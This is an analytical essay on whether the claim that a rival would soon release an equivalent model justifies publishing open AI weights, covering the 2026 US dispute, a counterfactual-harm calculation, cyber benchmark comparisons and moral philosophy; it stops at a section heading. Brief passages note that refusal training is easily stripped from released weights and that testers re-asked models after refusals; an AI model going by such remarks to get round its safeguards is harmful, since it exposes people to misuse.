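# The argument that someone else would have released an AI model anyway

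## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Developers who make the inevitability argument claim that releasing an AI model does little harm because someone else would soon have released a comparable one. Two Brown University students made a version of this argument in 2019, when they published their own copy of GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI was then holding back. EleutherAI, Stability AI and Meta have since made their own versions of the argument. In the summer of 2026, it became part of a dispute in Washington. Officials were weighing limits on Chinese models, and more than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter against restricting open models.

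### Weights and open releases

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To train it, computers run the model over an enormous collection of text or images and adjust the numbers after each batch so that the outputs slowly improve. Training takes a lot of chips and money, but it produces a file, sometimes a small one. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion jointly with researchers from LMU Munich and Runway ML on 22 August 2022, according to the company's *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion*. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, put the model's size at 890 million parameters and two gigabytes in a podcast interview that November, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*. Anyone with the file and a decent computer can run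 the model.

Most leading companies keep that file on their own servers and sell access to it. The user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, and the company can refuse the request, log it, close the account or change the model overnight. Such a model is closed. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify. (Many people in the field call this "open source", though purists reserve that term for releases that include the training data and code.)

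After an open release, the developer's safeguards restrict only the users who choose to keep them. Stable Diffusion shipped with a nudity filter, but Mostaque told his interviewer that users could adjust it or turn it off. Stability AI kept tighter restrictions on its own online service, where it could enforce them. Altering a model also takes much less computing power than training one. DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image model a new face or style from a handful of pictures, needed 48 gigabytes of video memory at first. Mostaque said hobbyists had cut that to eight within three weeks.

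Nobody can recall the file, either. The developer can take down the original download page, but people will still have copies and keep sharing them. Hedlin (2026) argues for open releases in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, but acknowledges that they have no "kill switch". The companies on both sides of the 2026 dispute acknowledge this too. A developer that holds a model back for too long can therefore still publish it later, but one that publishes too early cannot undo the release.

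### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. If this developer withholds the weights, another developer will soon publish a substitute, meaning a model with open weights that can do what the withheld one can do.
2. People who would have misused the withheld model will misuse the substitute instead, with about the same results.
3. Little extra harm happens in the time between the release and the date on which the substitute would have arrived.
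4. So the release makes only a small difference to the total harm, compared with what would have happened without it. (This difference is the release's counterfactual impact.)
5. A developer may do something useful if the harm it adds is small.

Therefore the developer may publish the weights.

The first three steps are predictions and the fifth is a moral principle. People tend to assert only step 1 and leave the listener to infer the rest. This is a problem because step 1 could be true while steps 2 and 3 are false.

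The same reasoning also reduces the benefits that can be credited to a release. If a substitute would have arrived in two months anyway, the students, researchers and small companies who gain from the release are getting a model only two months sooner. The inevitability argument can therefore remove an objection to publishing, but anyone who uses it still needs a separate reason to publish.

People who defend open releases usually believe that openness is good in itself. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed on 10 August 2026, relies almost entirely on that belief. Zuckerberg argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they ought to lose, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer. Similarly, if defenders had the same hacking tools as attackers, they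 would use them to harden their systems. This argument doesn't rely on other developers releasing similar models. If nobody else were ever going to publish a comparable model, the inevitability argument would have no force, but Zuckerberg's would be stronger, because the public would go without unless Meta released its own.

The inevitability argument is easy to confuse with an argument about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from models and tools already available. Marginal risk is measured against what exists now, while the inevitability argument compares the release with what others are predicted to release later. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January that is far better at finding software flaws than anything people can already download, and another lab would have published an equally capable one in July. The marginal risk in January comes from the whole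 jump in ability. The counterfactual impact is six months of earlier access, plus any lasting damage done in that time. If little harm resulted from the earlier access, a defender of the release could lose the argument about marginal risk and still win the one about inevitability.

Marginal risk and the claim that another lab would have released first also call for different evidence. Testers can estimate marginal risk before a release by comparing the new model with existing ones, as several developers now do, but nobody can observe what another lab would have done if the developer had waited.

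Mostaque shifted between the two in a single interview. He pointed out that DeepFaceLab, a free program for making deepfakes, had been around for years, which is a claim about marginal risk. He also predicted that this kind of technology was inevitable around the world.

### Four versions and the people who hold them

**Others can already build it.** EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's closed language model, in the open. By mid-2021 it had published two smaller models of the same type, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Its co-founder Connor Leahy answered worries about misuse in a post on the group's blog, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, as InfoQ (2021) reported. The post is the most complete statement of the inevitability argument by any developer discussed here. In it EleutherAI claims that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage on the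 day it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple the method was and anyone with enough money could then follow it. The post cites an OpenAI estimate that OpenAI's lead over replications was about six months at best. As evidence, it names six large models from other organisations, including Megatron-LM, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA. It argues that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, almost anyone could, and concludes that "attempting to keep this technology out of the hands of bad actors is futile".

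The evidence doesn't fully support that last sentence, because six well-funded organisations can have large models without a fraudster having access to one. EleutherAI addresses this by claiming that the most dangerous 1% of actors will cause more than 99% of the damage. If those actors can also pay for a model of their own, keeping the weights from everybody else prevents very little harm. But the post offers no evidence for the figure, and even a correct figure wouldn't show that the most dangerous actors are the well-funded ones.

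The assumption that attackers have money also explains how Leahy could hold two views that look inconsistent. He told VentureBeat that the spread of GPT-3-type models would not be "meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". He then said that EleutherAI's biggest influence would be to give academics and others with few resources a model to study. It is hard to defend the idea that the release would make a large difference to researchers but none to attackers unless the attackers are rich and the researchers are poor.

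EleutherAI also limited its argument. GPT-3 had existed for a year without catastrophe, which the group took as good evidence that models of that size were not dangerous on a world-ending scale. But it wrote that it would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. As the group used it, then, the argument covered only developers who follow others.

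**The technology is coming, so it should be open.** Mostaque made this version of the argument, though he held it more loosely than Leahy held his. He told Sifted that everyone in India, Thailand and other countries would use the technology within ten years, "and they will most likely use our models" rather than private companies' gated ones. He treated the technology as inevitable but thought its control was still undecided, and that Stability AI's choice mattered a great deal to who would have it. His main complaint in the Weights & Biases interview was that a few big companies would otherwise own the tools.

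On misuse he did argue from inevitability, or close to it. "The bad guys already have the technology," he said, and gave the example of Russia, which he credited with tens of thousands of the advanced chips needed to build such models. He also noted that Stable Diffusion had been in the hands of 4chan, an anonymous message board with a bad reputation, for ten weeks, and that its users had mostly made grotesques. (That is a claim that the harm is small, which is a different thing from a claim that the harm would have happened anyway.)

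Other remarks in the same interview weaken Mostaque's argument. He expected image models to proliferate "because we catalyzed it", and he said the company would force others to go open. If that is right, the later open models are partly a result of Stable Diffusion, so they can't prove that its release changed nothing. He also admitted that open image models had become this good at least a year sooner than he expected. He was paying for much of this research himself, and if even he could be wrong by a year, forecasts of when a substitute will arrive should have wide margins of error.

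**Rivals will steal or match the model anyway.** Zuckerberg made the argument about theft in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He said that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies could not stop a determined thief. He argued that closing the models would instead leave the best ones with a few large companies and hostile governments, while everybody else missed out.

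This argument is fairly strong when applied to governments, but it proves less than it seems to about misuse in general. Theft gives only the thief access to the model, and an intelligence service that steals one has little reason to post it online for criminals to use. Theft therefore undermines the case for keeping models secret from China, but it doesn't provide the substitute that step 1 requires.

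Zuckerberg makes the argument about matching in his August 2026 essay, where he writes that "innovations are quickly copied and absorbed within months". He uses it mainly to argue against slowing American labs down, and concludes that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He also credits export controls on chips with slowing foreign labs. Both points are hard to reconcile with any claim that withholding a model is pointless. If two months are that valuable to Meta, two months without a dangerous model might help the people defending against it.

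Meta has been less consistent in its practice than in its rhetoric. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that giving away Llama, the company's open model family, did not undercut its revenue, because Meta does not depend on selling access to models. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 he was saying Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In the 2026 essay he promised that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon", under safety criteria that its independent directors would approve.

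**If we do not, China will supply the world.** American commentators made this version of the argument in the autumn of 2026. Hedlin, writing on the day a US-China summit opened in Washington, observed that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. He argued that closed American models can't displace them, because open models are often cheaper and companies like to modify a model and keep their data on their own machines. If the United States leaves the open-weight market, he wrote, "there is a risk that China will distribute more dangerous models" everywhere. A month later, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a policy brief by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, called Chinese labs the global default for open weights. It cited independent tests in which Chinese models were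 far easier than American ones to persuade to break their safety rules.

Hedlin's argument differs from the others. Leahy held that a release would leave the amount of misuse roughly unchanged, while Hedlin holds that an American release would improve matters by displacing something worse. This is plausible for ordinary users, since a company that wants a cheap model it can modify will take a good American one if there is one. It is much less plausible for misuse, because an attacker picks whichever model is easiest to abuse, and the Chinese model would still be on the internet after a safer American one came out.

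Hedlin has a partial answer. He thinks American labs could find ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models, or to build in guardrails that users can't easily remove, and then share the methods with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks a country with its own frontier open models would be more credible when it proposed joint rules for them. These arguments support an American programme of safe open models, to which Hedlin wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars, but not a general permission to publish. Gupta, Fuller and Speer also attach conditions to release. They would give labs legal protection to cooperate on security, and in return the labs would publish capable models on a regular schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. They also complain that American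 open releases are voluntary and sporadic, which implies that at least the American ones are not inevitable.

### The dispute of July 2026

This debate intensified when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed several responses, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it suspected of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

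The companies' positions shifted within days. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading closed labs both favoured closer scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists from Fortune (2026) that "having more models is a good thing", without quite saying that he opposed a ban.

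On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The letter had 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*), but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI had signed by the following day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google signed the same weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). EleutherAI also signed. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reported that by 29 July Anthropic was the only frontier lab to have declined.

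The letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces in full, was meant to head off restrictions, but it hardly argues that someone else would release the models anyway. The signatories argue mostly that openness is good in itself. They say that start-ups and universities can build on advanced open models without paying frontier prices, that rival suppliers keep costs down, and that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider. On safety, they argue that outside researchers can examine open models and find their faults, and that relying on only a few closed models creates single points of failure.

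They come closest to the inevitability argument when they warn against premature restrictions that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". That warning is about where the industry will settle, not whether the harm from a given model would happen anyway. The letter never mentions China, and it says that a strong AI ecosystem "is not a foregone conclusion", which is close to the opposite of claiming that the outcome is inevitable.

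The signatories still make a slight appeal to inevitability when they discuss cyber defence. They concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Zuckerberg gave an example a few weeks later, saying that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had relied on widely available open models while it dealt with a security incident. That is decent evidence that open models help defenders, but the signatories treat the attackers' access as fixed and don't discuss where it comes from. Their reply works if attackers use stolen accounts or their own models, but if attackers use open-weight models, each release helps them as well as defenders, and earlier releases created part of the need for defence.

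Supporters have been blunter outside the letter. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander sums up their position as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", meaning that bad people will get open weights regardless, so good people should have them for protection. He presents the signatories as having endorsed that view, though their text doesn't go that far. Alexander treats user freedom as a separate argument, which he finds attractive, and he is neutral on a ban. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter more narrowly, as an attempt to counter any instinct in the government to limit open models on safety grounds.

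Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

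Commercial interest doesn't separate the two sides very well. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from rules that burden open ones, and Amodei was responding to that suspicion. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, open or closed, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Alexander questioned Amodei's statement because support for models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" might soon cover very few frontier models. The industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

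Amodei himself used a version of the inevitability argument to oppose banning American businesses from using Chinese models. He said a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people who would misuse the models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also conceded that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, which means that restraint by American labs alone would not be enough.

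Leahy saw very little that anyone could do to stop well-funded actors from catching up, but Amodei thinks policy can change how fast they do. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier. Zuckerberg agrees with him about the chips but defends distillation, on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe. If Amodei's measures worked, a substitute would take longer to arrive and step 1 of the argument would hold for fewer models. Amodei also proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The difficulty is getting China to agree. Amodei thinks Beijing might do so, at least for biological weapons, since it has as much to fear from them as anyone, but he presents this only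 as a hope and offers no sign in the statement that Beijing has agreed.

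## What must be true for the argument to justify a release?

A simple calculation shows how much the inevitability argument depends on timing. Suppose that people who misuse a model do harm at a steady rate of h per month until a horizon H months away, when the model stops mattering because defences have caught up with it or better models have made it obsolete. If the developer withholds the weights, someone else publishes a substitute after T months, and the same people then do the same harm with the substitute. The release therefore adds harm only in the months before the substitute arrives, or in all H months if none arrives before the horizon.

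So the release adds h × min(T, H), where min(T, H) is the smaller of the two numbers. The developer doesn't know T in advance and has to average over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability:

added harm = h × E[min(T, H)]

(E stands for the expected value, which is that weighted average.) Here is an invented example with a horizon of 36 months:

| When a substitute arrives | Probability | Months of harm added | Probability × months |
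| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In 3 months | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| In 12 months | 30% | 12 | 3.6 |
| Not within 36 months | 20% | 36 | 7.2 |
| Expected total | | | 12.3 |

The release adds 12.3 months of harm on average. That is about a third of the 36 months it would add if no substitute ever appeared, so the argument does lower the estimate of harm. But a developer who considered only the most likely date for a substitute would have estimated 3 months, about a quarter of the correct figure. Nearly 60% of the expected harm comes from the unlikely case in which nobody else publishes.

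This affects what evidence a developer should look for. If the fastest rival turns out to need one month instead of three, the total falls by only one month. If the chance of no substitute turns out to be 5% instead of 20%, with the difference going to the three-month case, the total falls to about 7.4 months. People who make the argument usually point to how close the nearest rival is, but ruling out a long wait would help their case more. The horizon matters for the same reason. If the model could do harm for 60 months, the total would rise to 17.1 months.

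A small number of months isn't enough on its own to justify a release, because the developer still has to multiply it by h, the expected harm per month. A year of slightly better spam might be tolerable. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, h is the monthly chance of that happening times the damage, which could be too high to accept for even one month.

### What counts as a substitute

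The formula assumes that the substitute does all the harm the original would have done. If the substitute could do only 80% of that harm, the release would also add the other 20% in every month after the substitute appeared. In the example, that adds 0.2 × (36 − 12.3), or 4.7 months, for a total of 17 months.

The other developer's model may be less capable, depending on the test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. In June the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that the security firm Semgrep and the Wall Street Journal both put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Anthropic's model at finding software flaws. But an attacker also has to exploit the flaws, and GLM-5.2 was much weaker at that. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI)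 tests models by having them attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July, NIST, the American standards agency, reported that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The best American models averaged 28.5. So T was about two months if the dangerous skill was finding flaws, and longer if it was breaking into a network unaided.

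Running costs support the argument. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run on Opus. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, over 800 times as many as Stable Diffusion, so most people can't run it at home. It would be only a partial substitute for a newly released model that had the same skills and fitted on a laptop.

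The substitute must also be as free of safeguards as the model being released. Existing open models meet this condition, but a closed model doesn't, even if it is equally capable. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers then asked again.

Adoption is harder to measure. Stable Diffusion was easy to adapt partly because it attracted so many hobbyists. A model with the same test scores but no such following would probably have done less harm and less good.

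Finally, the first release must not speed up later ones. Rivals can study published weights, build on them and copy the methods, and Mostaque credited Stable Diffusion with catalysing the image models that followed it. If a release brings forward a more dangerous successor by four months, and that successor adds 3h of harm a month, the extra harm is 12h, about as much as the original estimate. The formula leaves this out because it counts only the harm people do with the first model. Because a release can change when rivals release their own models, T also has to be estimated for a world without the release, which is very hard.

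### The benefits shrink too

The same discount applies to the benefits. If the model does good at a rate of b per month, the release adds b × E[min(T, H)] of good, and its net effect is:

(b − h) × E[min(T, H)]

Inevitability reduces the net harm or benefit of publishing a model early, but it can't turn harm into benefit. If the model does more harm than good each month, publishing it early is still a mistake, though a less important one. If it does more good than harm, the developer already had a case for publishing that didn't depend on anyone else.

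Discounting only the benefits or only the harms is a tempting error. Let b be 2 and h be 3, in the same units. The release in the example then has a net effect of −1 × 12.3, or −12.3. A developer who counts 36 months of benefits but only 12.3 months of harm gets 72 − 36.9, or +35.1, and wrongly concludes that the release does more good than harm.

The argument can legitimately change the verdict in some cases. A developer may gain something that a rival's release wouldn't give it, such as customers or reputation, and may ask whether it can pursue that gain if the added harm is small. That is a moral question, which the formula doesn't answer. The benefits and harms may also have different values of T, which could weaken or strengthen the case for release. Ordinary users can often get most of what they want from a closed model, so the release gives them only the extras that AISI lists for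 open weights, such as private hosting and a model that no provider can withdraw. But academics who need to inspect the weights may wait a long time for a substitute, while a rich government can train its own model at once. This was roughly Leahy's view of who gained from EleutherAI's models.

The defender's best answer is that developers aren't interchangeable. One may publish with better safeguards, fuller documentation or a better licence than whoever would otherwise have come first. The advantage can last beyond T, because users who have built on the better model may stay with it. This is a good reason to release, but these differences do much more to increase benefits than to prevent misuse. Documentation helps anyone who reads it. A strict licence restrains companies that worry about lawsuits, but a criminal can ignore it or use GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published under the permissive MIT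 licence. According to AISI, refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is often easy to undo with access to the weights. A developer that left the dangerous ability out of the model would have a stronger claim, but it would hardly need the inevitability argument.

A developer who argues that its release will change which model people use can't also argue that the release makes no difference.

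### What a few months can buy

The calculation so far treats the months before a substitute arrives only as months without harm. They may also reduce later harm, but only if defenders use them to prepare. The arithmetic is the same as for an incomplete substitute. If the head start lets defenders prevent a fifth of the later harm, releasing now adds 17 months of harm in the example instead of 12.3.

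Mythos Preview is the best test so far. It was a closed model, so Anthropic was deciding who could use it rather than whether to publish the weights, but the reasoning about delay is the same. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to developers who cared less about safety. This is step 1 of the inevitability argument, but Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from it, that defenders needed to get access first because others would soon have such models. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations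 that maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks published a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Anthropic chose these examples and had every reason to pick good ones, but the Firefox fixes protect everyone who installs the update.

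Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, did worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to the first public count, which Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and counted 629 patches. The share with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of known patches had grown by only about 100 a month. At that pace, the remaining flaws would take nearly four years to patch. The true backlog is smaller, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some will be false alarms. Patches also don't protect users until they are installed.

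The security company VulnCheck judges the record more harshly. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity compares 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains the gap between 217 and 629. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have shipped a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of what the delay achieved. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed quietly. Those fixes might be most of the benefit, but outsiders can't count them.

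Garrity's argument is stronger on the maintainers. The project behind curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's later scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. When there are too few people to check and repair flaws, another month of delay gains another month of their work, however many flaws the model can find in that time.

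Some of those flaws would also have come to light without Mythos Preview, so the project's benefits should be discounted in the same way as a release's. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure about the model's lead in finding them. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 organisations rose to 262% above its 2025 average in May, but that could be because companies suddenly spent so much on looking for them. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

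### Who gets to use the time

Scott Alexander thinks a six-month lead is very valuable. In an Astral Codex Ten post, he estimates that the best closed models are about that far ahead of the best open ones, and he expects the gap to last. Writing about an AI takeover, he argues that if the closed models are safe and the open ones dangerous, the closed ones will have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. He also expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open models before governments react, but he doesn't think campaigning for a ban beforehand is worth the political downside.

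AISI does apply the idea to hacking and calls the gap a "preparation time". It measured four to seven months for models released in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's later model. A lead can help, as it did in October, when OpenAI said that frontier AI had found two critical flaws in PHP before attackers did. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the emergency patches for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites.

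Critics of restriction reply that a lead helps only the defenders who have access to the model. By June, about 200 organisations had joined or were joining Glasswing, but Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A hospital or a small software company outside the programme had to wait. If a rival had published an equally capable model in the meantime, that hospital or company would have faced attackers without any practice in using such a model.

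This objection is right about some defenders. Companies that own their code can fix it as soon as they find a flaw. Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, and better tools would presumably have helped them more. But volunteer maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and giving Mythos Preview to everyone would have sent them more. By late October the curl project was so overloaded that it began accepting reports of low and medium severity only in public, as Cornelißen notes. Most other organisations need the patches, which they can install without access to the model.

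Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the restriction prevented very much. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes an earlier passage in which he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. He thought that if the weights of Mythos Preview had got out in April, there would have been more attacks, but it would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". In the formula's terms, he thinks h is modest. A run of critical flaws, including the ones in PHP, followed in what some people called Black October. Lambert wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by the passage but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not have been the right word for what was coming.

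His comparison is useful evidence about h in the autumn of 2026, though a month is a short time to see attacks and trace them to a model. It is weaker evidence about April, because Mozilla and the other partners had been patching flaws for months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. Attackers with an open Mythos Preview in the spring would have found all of those flaws unpatched.

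## Does it excuse a harmful act that someone else would have done it?

The last step of the inevitability argument is moral. Even if a developer knows that another lab will publish an equivalent model next week, that may not excuse its own release. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether this kind of knowledge excuses a harmful act, mostly using weapons scientists and murderers as examples. Australian judges have faced the same question about coal mines.

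### If refusing changes nothing

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it anyway. Glover worries that this excuse would cover almost anything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer. Few people would accept it from a torturer, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute if you judge acts by their consequences, as he does. If the same weapons get made either way, refusing the job does no good that could outweigh the lost salary.

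Glover's main reply is that the excuse is true much less often than people claim. A scientist who refuses weapons work might find more useful research to do, which the other applicants probably wouldn't have looked for. Refusing on principle also lowers the standing of weapons work among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such acts, he writes, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But he admits that these side effects won't settle every case. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer might be right to accept. By this reasoning, a famous AI lab has less of an excuse than two students, because more people notice when it refuses.

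Glover also distinguishes making no difference from making too small a difference to matter. He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one lunch. A release that brings misuse forward by a fortnight may likewise do almost no harm to each of millions of people, but the developer still has to add up those harms.

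In career advice, the same reasoning is called replaceability. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next applicant would have saved nine, hiring her saves only one more life a week. He then applies this to harmful jobs. Suppose an altruist becomes a petrochemical engineer to give most of her salary to charity. If the person who would otherwise have got the job would have caused at least as much pollution, she makes nobody worse off and the charities gain. MacAskill's real-life model is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories badly for the Nazis and spent the money on saving 1,200 Jews.

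MacAskill accepts the argument that someone else would have done it only under certain conditions. The argument is easiest to accept when nobody ends up worse off. If the choice changes who gets hurt, he requires the harm to be an unintended side effect and the good to be much larger than the harm. He doubts, for example, that an army may bomb a factory and kill 100 civilians to save 101 others. He also won't defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing or child trafficking, no matter how much the person gives to charity.

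An AI release rarely leaves everyone as well off as they would otherwise have been, because criminals can use the model to attack people in the weeks before another developer releases a similar one. To justify the release, the developer therefore needs benefits much larger than the harms. A shorter wait for the similar model doesn't help, because it reduces the benefits and the harms alike.

Even people who like the idea of replaceability have found its basic version too simple. Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference* (2012) that whoever would have taken your job takes another one instead, which displaces a third person, and so on. Similarly, a rival lab that is beaten to a release does something else with its staff and chips, perhaps training a stronger model. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill and Todd helped to found, partly took the argument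 back in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It said that anyone who wants to be confident of having little impact needs to do "much more detailed analysis", and that people who fit a job well are probably hard to replace. If that holds for labs too, the lab with the best model is the least justified in assuming that another would take its place.

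### Whose act it is

Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, describes a case in which the excuse looks even stronger. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such objection and will push the research harder, so George could slow the research down by taking the job. Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results, George should clearly accept.

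Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He objects that utilitarianism leaves no room for the idea that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. In *Utilitarianism* (1973), the book with J. J. C. Smart from which the case comes, he argues that George can't treat a conviction he has built his life around as one more thing to give up whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences, and that demanding this of him is an attack on his integrity.

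This isn't an absolute rule. In Williams's companion case, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim kills one. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, though he objects to any theory that makes the decision easy.

Glover replied that people who refuse on these grounds keep their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences. He named the attitude after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world but not through him. Glover suspected that we admire people like Solzhenitsyn so much that we wrongly assume their principle must be right. His reply is strong in Jim's case, where nineteen more people would die if Jim refused. It is much weaker against a developer who withholds a model. If a rival really is going to publish the same thing next week, the public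 loses one week of access, and most of the other losses fall on the developer, who misses out on customers and attention.

The appeal to integrity has a different weakness. As MacAskill points out, it applies only to people whose convictions the act would violate. Zuckerberg thinks that spreading powerful AI widely makes everybody safer, so he doesn't violate his convictions by releasing a model. A lab would be in George's position if it told the public its model was too dangerous to release and then released it because a competitor was about to.

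### Two people who each do enough to kill

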